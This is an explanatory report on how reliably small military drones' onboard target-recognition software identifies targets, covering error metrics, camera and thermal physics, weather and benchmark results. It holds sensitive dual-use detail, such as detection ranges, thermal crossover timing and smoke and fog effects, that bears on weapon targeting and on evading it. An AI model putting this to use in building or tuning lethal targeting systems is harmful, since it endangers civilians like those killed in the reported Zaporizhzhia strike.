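# How Reliably Small Drones Recognise Targets in Cluttered and Contested Environments

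## What onboard target recognition does and how its errors are measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "tank", "truck" or "person". On a small military drone the sensor is usually a video or thermal camera. The software runs on a processor aboard the aircraft, so it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Russia and Ukraine both use such drones in combat. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes models on both sides that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves to them, though fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

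Onboard target recognition uses cheap equipment. Many small drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. A small add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, gives an FPV drone target recognition and guidance for the last stretch of flight, according to speakers in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets for these modules because inexpensive chips can run the models and engineers can retrain them quickly.

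Automatic target recognition is much older than these drones. Radar operators in the Second World War learned to tell aircraft apart by listening to the returned signal as sound, and engineers later wrote programs to do the sorting. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the later history of the field in radar images taken from aircraft and satellites, which differ a good deal from drone video. Early programs modelled the background statistically and flagged whatever stood out, using a threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate constant. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed a three-stage system that quickly screened for regions that might hold a target, examined them more closely to discard natural clutter, and classified what was left. For the next two decades engineers designed by hand the features,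 such as textures and patterns of reflection, that separated one vehicle from another. In the 2010s neural networks that learned these features from labelled images became the main method. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types that dates from the 1990s, recent methods score so high that there is little room left to improve. But Zhou and colleagues report that models often do worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes.

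### From camera frame to steering command

A drone's camera may produce frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but many compact models (detectors small enough to run in real time on the processor a small drone can carry) work on images of about 640 by 640 pixels. The software therefore shrinks each frame, and a truck 30 pixels long becomes 10 pixels long. This loss is serious because recognition needs a minimum number of pixels on the target.

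The detector is a neural network that passes the pixels through many layers of filters and produces thousands of candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size and a confidence score for every class in the training data. The software deletes near-duplicates around the same object, then discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold set by the developer. Two boxes might survive, one marked "truck, 0.91" around a truck and another marked "truck, 0.55" around a shed. An ordinary detector has no label for objects outside its training, so a combine harvester either scores below the threshold or is labelled as the class it most resembles.

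A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame by position, motion and appearance, so a truck that disappears behind a tree for half a second still counts as the same object when it reappears. The guidance software measures how far the tracked box is from where it should be in the image and converts that offset into commands to the motors or control surfaces. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

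### Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection

Most combat drones with machine vision use only the end of this chain. The pilot finds the target on a screen and marks it, and software then steers the drone onto it during the final approach. This is called terminal guidance. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. Terminal guidance needs a tracker, but it does not have to sort objects into classes. It typically fails by losing the target. Combat footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then veer at the last moment into a pile of debris.

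In autonomous target selection, the drone chooses which object to attack without human approval. No one supervises the steps from detection to attack, so if the detector wrongly marks a shed as a target, the drone can attack it.

American policy draws a similar line. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that homes in on a target the operator selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its homing software. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. But if the operator specifies only a general class, such as any tank of a given model within an area, the drone selects the target.

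The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions rest on the operator's role, not the technology, so the same aircraft can fall under either definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The article also describes a case that the directive leaves unclear. A swarm is sent after a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier but finds that they have scattered. If it then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say that a human selected them. A 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

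Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation published that August, reports that machine vision had worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that pilots were still flying most drones in June and that Ukraine kept to the principle of a human in the loop for combat decisions. But both the Russian and Ukrainian armies are testing drones that select their own targets, and at least one such test has killed people. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had set the station as the destination and that the software, trained to recognise propane tanks, had selected the object to hit.

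The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached a tank. We can therefore learn little about target recognition from the deaths, because the immediate failure was in how the drone flew. The investigators inferred autonomy from the drones' lack of antennas, the small computer on board and code that listed target classes. Such evidence can show what a model is built to detect, but measuring how often it is right requires counting its correct and incorrect identifications.

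### Counting the errors

An error count can refer to any of three tasks that military engineers distinguish, each harder than the last and requiring more detail in the image. Detection establishes that something of interest is present. Recognition assigns it to a class, such as tank or truck. Identification names the particular type, such as a T-72 or a Leopard 2. A claim of "95% accuracy" means very little until the reader knows which task it describes. The terms are also used inconsistently. In computer vision, a "detector" both locates and classifies objects, whereas Zhou and colleagues note that "detection" in early radar papers often meant only the first screening. Even correct identification of the type does not establish whose vehicle it is, since both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s.

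To score a detector, researchers run it on images in which people have already marked the real targets. A reported target that really is one is a true positive. A reported target that is something else is a false positive, or false alarm. A real target without a report is a miss, or false negative, and a non-target that the model rightly leaves alone is a true negative. Three rates follow:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds: true positives divided by true positives plus misses.
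- Precision is the share of reported targets that really are targets: true positives divided by all reports.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the model reports as targets: false positives divided by all non-targets.

The table applies them to a hypothetical test with 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and 900 are civilian objects such as cars, tractors and sheds. Every row uses the same detector at a different threshold.

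| Threshold | True positives | Misses | False positives | True negatives | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 80% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 895 | 60% | 92% | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes fifteen of the twenty false alarms but doubles the misses. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 finds ten more vehicles but adds seventy false alarms. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, so choosing a threshold is a military and legal decision about which error is worse. Some studies combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (0.80 in the middle row). F1 weights the two equally, which a commander may have no reason to do.

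In the middle row, the false-positive rate is 2.2%, but 20% of the reported targets are wrong. These figures are easy to confuse because both count the same twenty errors, the first as a share of all non-targets and the second as a share of all reports. The share of wrong reports would be higher still where military vehicles are rarer among the traffic.

The false-positive rate is also difficult to use with open video, because every patch of field is a candidate and nobody can say how many non-targets there are. Researchers therefore often report false alarms per image or per minute instead, or only precision.

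### Average precision

A detector also has to put its box in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect fit, and many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a small target than for a large one. If the predicted box is 3 pixels too far to the right, a target 80 pixels square has an IoU of 0.93, but a target 8 pixels square has an IoU of 0.45 and counts as an error.

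Average precision (AP), the standard benchmark score, combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Suppose the test images contain four targets and the detector returns five boxes. From the highest confidence score to the lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, so the detector misses one target. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed target counts as zero. Averaging over the four targets gives an AP of (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Most then average AP over all classes to get mean average precision (mAP), and the stricter ones also average over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95.

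AP summarises performance across all thresholds, but a drone flies with only one, so an AP of 0.69 does not mean a 31% chance of attacking the wrong object. In the example, the same AP of 0.69 covers a threshold just below the second box's score, which yields two reports, both correct, and one just below the fifth, which yields five reports, two of them wrong.

The score also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A box that sits slightly off a real tank lowers AP under a strict IoU limit, although the drone would still hit the tank. Labelling a tank as an armoured personnel carrier also lowers AP, as does labelling a bus as a tank. An average over classes can hide the difference between a good result on tanks and a bad one on people.

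AP scores boxes in individual images, whereas an attack is one decision at the end of a long stretch of video. At 30 frames a second, a detector that draws one false box per thousand frames draws nearly two a minute. A tracker can filter out most of these if they disappear quickly, but not a bus that looks like a missile launcher from the drone's angle of approach, because the resemblance persists from frame to frame.

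### Confidence scores and calibration

The 0.91 beside the truck is a confidence score, which is not necessarily the probability that the box holds a real target. The network converts a raw output to a number between 0 and 1, and training raises that number for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. This training does not guarantee that the model is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 hold a real target, and that the scores are equally accurate at every other level.

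To check whether a model's scores match its accuracy, researchers collect all boxes with scores near 0.9 from images not used in training and count how many hold real targets. If 140 of 200 do, the model is right 70% of the time when its scores imply about 90%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all score levels, weighted by the number of boxes at each level.

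Developers can often repair poor calibration by fitting a correction on held-out images, for instance by dividing the raw outputs by a constant. A correction that keeps the boxes in the same order doesn't change AP. Two detectors can therefore have the same AP even if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct for one and 70% for the other. The correction may also stop working under domain shift, a difference between the training images and the images met in use that lowers performance, because scores can stay high while accuracy falls. For example, a threshold that a developer checked on clear summer footage may not be reliable in November fog.

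Evidence on how often compact models are right comes from several sources. Physical theory gives the limits of what a small camera can resolve. Benchmarks compare many models on the same labelled images, and controlled experiments change one condition at a time, such as smoke, darkness or a camouflage net. Military trials test whole systems in the field, sometimes alongside human observers. Combat reports come closest to actual use but seldom include counts of misses and false alarms.

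## What optics, heat and weather allow a small drone's camera to see

Software cannot recognise a target that the camera has barely recorded. How well the camera records a target depends on how many pixels the target covers, how much its brightness or temperature differs from its surroundings, and how much the air between the target and the camera reduces that difference. Engineers have equations for all three, most of which predate small drones, and the calculations for a cheap camera are short.

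### Pixels on the target

At a distance R, a camera with a field of view of angle FOV captures a scene 2R·tan(FOV/2) wide. With a 40-degree field of view, the scene at 1 km is 728 m wide. In an image 640 pixels wide, which is common for thermal sensors and is also the width to which many compact models shrink video frames, each pixel then covers about 1.1 m. A tank 7 m long and 2.3 m high, seen from the side, is about six pixels long and two high, and a person half a metre wide fills less than half a pixel across. At 300 m each pixel covers 34 cm, so the tank is about 20 pixels long and 7 high, and a standing person is about 5 pixels tall and one and a half wide.

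A narrower lens puts more pixels on the target. With a 10-degree view, the tank at 1 km spans 26 pixels, but the picture covers only about a seventeenth as much ground, so searching a field takes far longer. That matters less to a pilot who already knows where the target is than to software that must find its own. Developers can also run the model on the full 1,920-pixel frame in overlapping tiles, which triples the pixels along each side of the target but takes several times as much computing per frame.

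The usual way to estimate how many pixels a camera needs on a target is to apply the criteria that John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published in 1958. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) describes how Johnson used image intensifiers to view scale models of military vehicles alongside charts of bars. He expressed each task as the number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) that the observer must be able to resolve across the target's smaller dimension. A line pair needs at least two pixels. The table applies Johnson's criteria to the 640-pixel camera with the 40-degree view.

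| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Range for a tank 2.3 m high | Range for a person 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 | 1,010 m | 220 m |
| Recognition | 4 | 8 | 250 m | 55 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 13 | 160 m | 34 m |

The criteria describe human observers who succeed half the time. A drone at 100 km/h covers 250 m in nine seconds, so this camera gives an observer a 50% chance of telling a tank from a truck only near the end of the flight.

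The chance of recognising a target falls quickly with distance. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) calculates this chance with a standard curve, P = x^E / (1 + x^E), where x is the number of line pairs resolved on the target divided by the number needed for 50% success, and E = 2.7 + 0.7x. Halving the distance doubles x, so an observer who recognises the tank half the time at 250 m would succeed 94% of the time at 125 m and 11% of the time at 500 m, if contrast stayed the same.

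These ranges ignore blur, noise and the atmosphere. *Thermal Imager Range* (Perić, Livada and colleagues, 2019) uses a nearly identical rule of 2, 7 and 13 pixels and calls the resulting range "always highly optimistic". For thermal cameras, one reason is diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a lens opening, which is worse at long wavelengths. The blur angle is about 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the opening. With a 10 mm opening and thermal radiation of 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the blur at 1 km is 1.2 m wide, about the width that one pixel covers in the example. Green light through the same opening blurs over only 7 cm. A thermal sensor with finer pixels behind that lens would therefore add little detail.

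A thermal camera can detect a warm object smaller than a pixel, because each pixel averages the temperatures of everything inside it. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras*, give the example of a pixel that is 30% target at 20°C and 70% background at 5°C, which reads 9.5°C. The target appears as a faintly warm dot with no outline and the wrong temperature. To measure temperature accurately, they recommend at least 10 pixels across the object, which means flying at about 80 m for a one-metre animal and their 640-pixel camera.

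Specialists treat such dots as a separate problem. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) cites a definition of a "small" infrared target as one that covers less than 9 by 9 pixels. Targets of this size have little shape to recognise, and the tank at 1 km is well under the limit. Software may detect the tank as a warm spot, but a car with a hot engine also appears as one.

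### Heat and thermal crossover

Every object emits radiation at a rate of εσT⁴ per square metre of surface, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction the surface emits of the maximum possible at that temperature. At everyday temperatures the radiation is strongest between about 8 and 14 micrometres, in the long-wave infrared. Uncooled thermal cameras, the kind light and cheap enough for small drones, work in this band. Cooled cameras often use the mid-wave band, from 3 to 5 micrometres.

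An opaque surface that emits little infrared reflects most of what reaches it, so a bare metal panel facing a clear sky can look much colder than it is because much of the radiation the camera receives is the sky's weak radiation. Engineers therefore use the apparent temperature difference, which is the real temperature difference that would produce the same signal. Perić and colleagues report that a 1% change in emissivity has about the same effect in the long-wave band as a 0.9-degree change in temperature. They also report that range calculations conventionally assume a 2-degree difference between target and background, although nobody can know the true figure in the field. An emissivity difference of about 2% between paint and grass could thus produce or cancel nearly all of the assumed signal.

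Sunshine changes the temperature difference between a target and its surroundings through the day. A thin steel panel stores little heat, so its temperature follows the sun closely. Soil conducts heat downwards by day and releases it after dark, while leaves cool by evaporating water. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Weather Effects*, most metal targets heat and cool faster than the ground and vegetation around them. A parked truck is therefore warmer than the field in the afternoon and colder at night. The two temperatures cross twice a day, usually in the morning and again towards evening, in what is called thermal crossover. For a time the truck has almost no thermal contrast, although an ordinary camera may show it clearly if there is enough light.

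According to the manual, a crossover lasts a few seconds in bright sunshine and several minutes under cloud. Its effect on recognition depends on how small a temperature difference the software can use. Suppose the difference between a truck and the field around it changes by 10 degrees an hour. A camera sensitive to 0.05 degrees, a typical figure according to Burke and colleagues, would be unable to distinguish the truck for only 36 seconds. But the temperature of natural ground varies from spot to spot, so a detector might need a difference of 1 degree to pick out the truck, which would extend the poor period to 12 minutes. On an overcast day, with the difference changing by 2 degrees an hour, it would last an hour. Parts of a vehicle also fade at different times, because thick armour warms and cools more slowly than a thin door, so a half-faded tank may have an outline that no training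 image contains.

Krusinger, in *The Relation Between Isolated Tree Brightness Temperature and Grass Background Brightness Temperature*, found that evergreen trees and grass reached equal apparent temperatures in the early morning, at times that shifted systematically with the season. A fixed schedule of the hours when a thermal camera has trouble telling two materials apart would therefore be wrong for part of the year, and each pair of materials would need its own schedule.

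People produce their own heat, but they too lose contrast when the ground warms up. Burke and colleagues flew a thermal camera 15 m above the same South African terrain twice in one morning. At 08:00 five people stood out clearly, but by 09:30 the ground had warmed so much that the three people marked in the published image are hard to find without the arrows. Warm rock caused the same problem in one coastal scene from *WiSARD* (2023), a set of search-and-rescue images, where a thermal model missed the people altogether.

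Weather mostly weakens thermal contrast. Rain and snow cool target and background towards the same temperature, wind brings both closer to air temperature, and thick, low cloud reduces the solar heating that made them differ. Wet ground also warms slowly, because water takes a lot of heat to warm and more to evaporate. According to the U.S. Army manual, dry air cools a moist background and so increases its contrast with the target, whereas in humid air the contrast is minimal. A film of water on paint, metal and soil also makes their emissivities more similar.

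A running engine is the main exception, because rain does little to cool the engine compartment or exhaust. A working vehicle may therefore stand out more in rain than in dry weather, as the ground around it cools. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts and tracks among the thermal cues that can give away a vehicle despite paint or foliage, though special coatings can reduce them. The heat shows that someone has recently driven the vehicle, but not whether it is an army truck or a farmer's. A tank parked under trees with its engine off since the previous day does not give off this heat.

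### Fog, smoke, dust and rain

Droplets and particles in the air scatter some of the target's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, which makes the picture greyer and lowers its contrast. In uniform air, contrast falls exponentially with distance R as C = C0·exp(-βR), where C0 is the contrast close up and β measures how strongly the air attenuates light. Visibility V is conventionally the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so V = -ln(0.02)/β ≈ 3.912/β.

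In fog with 500 m visibility, the extinction coefficient β is 7.8 per kilometre. About 46% of the contrast remains at 100 m, 21% at 200 m and 10% at 300 m. A truck that differs from the field behind it by 40 of an ordinary image's 256 brightness levels at close range differs by about four at 300 m. Software can increase the contrast again, but it amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor.

Forecasts need careful reading because weather services use a different threshold. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, automatic sensors in Britain report visibility as the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the marine navigation body IALA, gives 5% as the agreed value for practical observations and 2% for ideal conditions. With the 5% definition, β is about 3/V, and in fog that a weather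 station reports as 500 m, about 17% of the contrast survives at 300 m. Both this figure and the earlier 10% are rough guides, because Lee and Shang (2016) argue in *Visibility* that the classical link between visibility and attenuation works only for ordinary objects tens of kilometres away and fails for large objects at a few hundred metres, where small drones operate.

Thermal radiation follows the same exponential law with a different β, and the difference depends largely on the ratio of particle size to wavelength. A particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters very little radiation, while one about as wide as the wavelength or wider removes much of the radiation that hits it. Visible light has wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.75 micrometres and long-wave infrared about 8 to 14. Much of the smoke from burning wood or oil consists of particles under 1 micrometre, which are wide enough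 to block visible light but much smaller than a thermal wavelength, so a thermal camera can often see through smoke that an ordinary camera cannot. According to the U.S. Army manual, long-wave thermal sights can see through white phosphorus smoke if it is thin. Armies also make smokes with metal or graphite flakes large enough to block infrared. Fine dust behaves like smoke, but the coarse dust that vehicles, explosions and rotors throw up includes grains tens of micrometres wide, which obstruct both kinds of camera until they settle.

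Predictions of how well cameras see through fog differ widely. Burke and colleagues calculated that thick fog blocks half of visible light within about 1 m but takes 10 km to block half of thermal radiation. Their model included only droplets of 1 to 10 micrometres. *Millimeter Wave High Resolution Radar Accuracy in Fog Conditions* gives the typical range as 5 to 50 micrometres, and droplets of that size scatter thermal radiation strongly. The visible-light figure is also hard to accept because it implies a visibility of under 6 m.

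Beier and Gemperlein (2004), of the German aerospace centre DLR, gave a more cautious estimate in *Simulation of infrared detection range at fog conditions for Enhanced Vision Systems*, which modelled what infrared cameras could add for pilots landing in fog. The camera maker FLIR summarises the results in *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?* In fog with a visual range of 1,220 m, both infrared bands did better than the eye. At 610 m, only the long-wave band kept a clear advantage, with about four times the visual range. At about 300 m and below, thermal cameras offered virtually no gain. The simulation assumed a target 10 degrees warmer than its background, five times the conventional 2 degrees, so if anything it overstates the cameras' performance. A thermal camera is thus most useful to a drone unit in thin and moderate fog, and will probably help little in dense fog.

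Raindrops are far wider than the wavelengths that ordinary and thermal cameras detect, so drop size alone gives thermal cameras no advantage in rain. *Free-Space Quantum Key Distribution* (2016), which deals with sending laser signals through the air, gives raindrop diameters of 200 to 2,000 micrometres. Rain obscures the view less than fog containing the same amount of water, because a gram of water in 10-micrometre droplets has a hundred times the cross-section of a gram in 1 mm drops. Even so, FLIR reports that infrared performance in rain falls sharply between 100 and 500 m.

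To combine these effects, engineers start with the apparent temperature difference at the target, reduce it for the air, look up the finest bar pattern the camera can resolve at the remaining difference, count how many such line pairs fit across the target, and read the probability from the curve. For the tank at 250 m in clear air, with Perić and colleagues' β of 0.2 per kilometre, a 2-degree difference falls to 1.9 degrees at the camera, and the number of pixels sets the limit. In fog with 300 m visibility, which weakens thermal radiation at least as much as visible light, the same difference falls to less than 0.08 degrees. That is barely above the sensitivity of a typical camera, so the eight pixels the tank still covers from top to bottom contain almost nothing except noise.

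### From human observers to trained networks

Johnson's criteria poorly predict what a neural network can recognise, and they have weaknesses even for people. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch conclude in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that the original version no longer reflects current research. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, who worked at the Army's night vision laboratory, found it inaccurate for many digital cameras because it counts only the finest visible detail and ignores how clearly the coarser detail shows. Their replacement adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum a person can see at every level of detail.

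They also argue that no one can say at what range a sensor can identify a T-72 without specifying which other vehicles it might be. In the 1991 Gulf War the Iraqi army used T-72s, while Egypt, an American ally, owned both Soviet-built T-62s and American-built M60s. Telling friend from foe would have been harder if the Egyptians had brought T-62s, which look more like T-72s. In one experiment with twelve vehicles, observers were more successful at the same distances after three vehicles that resembled others in the set were removed.

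Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report that background clutter can change the range at which observers find a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the sensor. The low pixel count for detection also does not reflect how often people make mistakes. Observers in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's search experiments typically zoomed in on several false alarms before finding a real target. Even well-trained observers looking at clear, close images were wrong about 10% of the time.

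None of these figures applies directly to a compact model. A network may miss a tank 60 pixels long because its training images showed tanks only from the side. It may also find a vehicle with fewer pixels than Johnson's criteria require by using several frames or the track marks behind it, though it then relies partly on the surroundings. The camera maker Axis warns customers that analytics software may need more pixels than the rules for human viewers suggest. The theory also doesn't predict which wrong label a network will choose or how high its confidence score will be. Optics can rule out identifying a tank's type from an image two pixels high, but only tests of the model itself can give its error rate for a tank 20 pixels long in clear air.

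## Benchmarks on small, distant objects seen from drones

A benchmark measures how often a trained network finds objects of a given size and labels them correctly, which optical theory cannot predict. Most researchers who work on drone cameras use VisDrone, a set of images and videos that a team at Tianjin University collected in 14 Chinese cities. Its main image set has 6,471 pictures for training, 548 for validation and 1,610 for testing. Annotators drew boxes around people, cars, vans, buses, trucks and several kinds of two- and three-wheelers, all civilian. By convention, an object is small if its box has an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels and large if the area is more than 96 by 96. Small objects make up 54% of VisDrone according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) and 68% according to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026).

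### Why detectors miss small objects

A detector passes the image through layers that repeatedly halve its width and height. Compact models in YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular family of fast detectors, typically predict on three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. An object 16 pixels square covers four cells of the finest grid and a quarter of one cell of the coarsest. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added a grid with 4-pixel cells to a very small detector, so that the same object covers 16 cells. AP on small objects rose by 31% relative to its original value.

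*When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) measures how recall depends on object size, defined as the square root of the bounding box's area in the image that enters the network. On VisDrone, a small YOLO model found a quarter of objects at 5.6 pixels, half at 8.7 and three quarters at 14.3. For the 640-pixel camera with a 40-degree view, a tank seen from the side measures 8.7 pixels at about 400 m, and a standing person does at about 95 m. These ranges assume that the model detects tanks as well as it detects the Chinese traffic in VisDrone.

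Low resolution explains only part of the loss in recall. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell by about 3 percentage points. It was about a further 9 points lower for objects that were originally small, even after they were enlarged to the same apparent size. Becker and colleagues suggest that small objects are more often crowded together or partly hidden. If so, a drone with a longer lens would still miss some of them.

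Small objects also give a network little to learn from, because each covers only a few of the two million pixels in a full high-definition frame. Annotators overlook many of them. In *Toward Versatile Small Object Detection with Temporal-YOLOv8* (2024), van Leeuwen, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO explain that training also discourages a model from reporting tiny targets at all, because it penalises boxes that overlap poorly with the true one, and on a tiny target even a slight offset brings a heavy penalty. The team enlarged every training box to at least 15 pixels a side. Without this step, the mAP of their best model fell from 0.839 to 0.673.

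Overlap rules also distort test scores. A predicted box that is a pixel or two off a tiny target can fall below the usual intersection-over-union (IoU) limit of 0.5. It then counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the model found the target. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore accepted any overlap of at least 1%.

Cluttered backgrounds cause false alarms. Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring*, list rubbish bins and air-conditioning units among the objects detectors mistake for vehicles. *LAF-YOLOv10* breaks down the errors that YOLOv10n, a "nano" model with 2.7 million parameters, makes on VisDrone. Missed objects lowered its AP by 12.3 points and false alarms on the background by 8.1, compared with 5.2 for badly placed boxes and 3.8 for wrong classes. In one motorway scene, it found all 18 vehicles but also reported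 four more in the lane markings.

### The STORE study

Few benchmarks include military vehicles because armies rarely publish images of them. For *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) had access to an unpublished image set from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. They work at the research institutes TNO, Fraunhofer IOSB and the Austrian Institute of Technology, and at defence firms including Rheinmetall, Kongsberg and Hensoldt. According to Thales' *AI-assisted optronics*, STORE aims to build a shared image database and algorithms for the imaging systems of ground platforms, so small drones are not its main focus.

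Liezenga and colleagues used a selection of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with boxes around 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, armoured personnel carriers, and civilian cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them. The images had never left the consortium, so no public model could have been trained on them.

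The team tested six generations of YOLO and two transformer detectors, RT-DETR and D-FINE, whose networks can relate distant parts of an image to one another. They ran each model as released, trained on large collections of mostly everyday photographs, and again after fine-tuning it on VisDrone. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, in percent, for the best versions of each family. The letters after the YOLO and D-FINE names show model size (M for medium, L for large, X for extra large, C for the largest YOLOv9 in the test). R101 is a deeper network than R50.

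| Model | From the air, as released | From the air, fine-tuned | From the ground, as released | From the ground, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 L | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLOv8 L | 13.4 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv8 X | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv9 C | 13.6 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
| YOLOv10 X | 13.5 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 12.9 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
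| D-FINE M | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

The best aerial score was 27.1%, from RT-DETR R50 after fine-tuning on VisDrone. VisDrone contains no tanks, so the gain of almost ten points probably came from training on small objects and overhead views. Fine-tuning lowered every model's score on footage from the ground.

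Object size mattered more than the choice of model. With both viewpoints combined, RT-DETR R101 as released scored 54.9% on large objects, 25.0% on medium ones and 7.7% on small ones under the stricter score, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. No model scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air. All the released models scored at least 58% on people who appeared large in the image.

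Larger models generally did better. The best version in each YOLO family was a large one, not one of the nano or small versions intended for weak processors. The advantage was less consistent in the aerial footage, where, after fine-tuning, RT-DETR R50 beat the deeper R101 and YOLOv8 L beat the larger X. Larger models are also slower. In *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection*, Wang and Zhang (2026) timed another RT-DETR version, with 32 million parameters, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that a drone can carry. It processed 18 frames a second, against 41 for the 3-million-parameter YOLOv8n.

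The test setup lowered the scores. No model had been trained on military vehicles, so the results show what developers can achieve with civilian data alone. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The models also processed images at 640 by 640 pixels, which made distant targets even smaller.

Models trained on civilian traffic sometimes drew a tank's box around the hull alone, while annotators included the gun barrel. This lowered some scores, though the difference would hardly matter in an attack. If the barrel extends 2.5 m beyond a 7 m hull, a perfect box around the hull in a side view has an IoU of 7/9.5, or 0.74, with the annotator's box. It counts as correct at 0.5 but fails five of the ten limits in the stricter score. When the camera looks down on a tank with its turret turned sideways, the barrel can more than double the area of the annotator's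 box, and the model's box then fails at 0.5 too.

The test was much easier than target recognition in one respect. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class to score civilian models, so a model that labelled a T-72 as a bus received full credit. The 27.1% therefore does not measure how well a model distinguishes tanks from cars.

The aerial result also rests on only 654 frames from 13 videos, all from one military site in France. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so a gap of one or two points between models may be chance. All the ground footage came from Norway, much of it in snow, so the data cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place and weather.

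### Compact models on VisDrone

Models trained and tested on the same kind of image do better, but by less than one might expect. *LAF-YOLOv10* compares nano models from four YOLO generations, all retrained with the same settings at 640 pixels. AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 27.4% for YOLOv5n, 32.1% for YOLOv8n, 31.8% for YOLOv10n and 32.2% for YOLO11n, so the three newest were nearly equal. Modifying YOLOv10n with a 4-pixel grid and other changes raised its AP to 35.1%, but cut its speed on the Orin Nano from 32 frames a second to 24.

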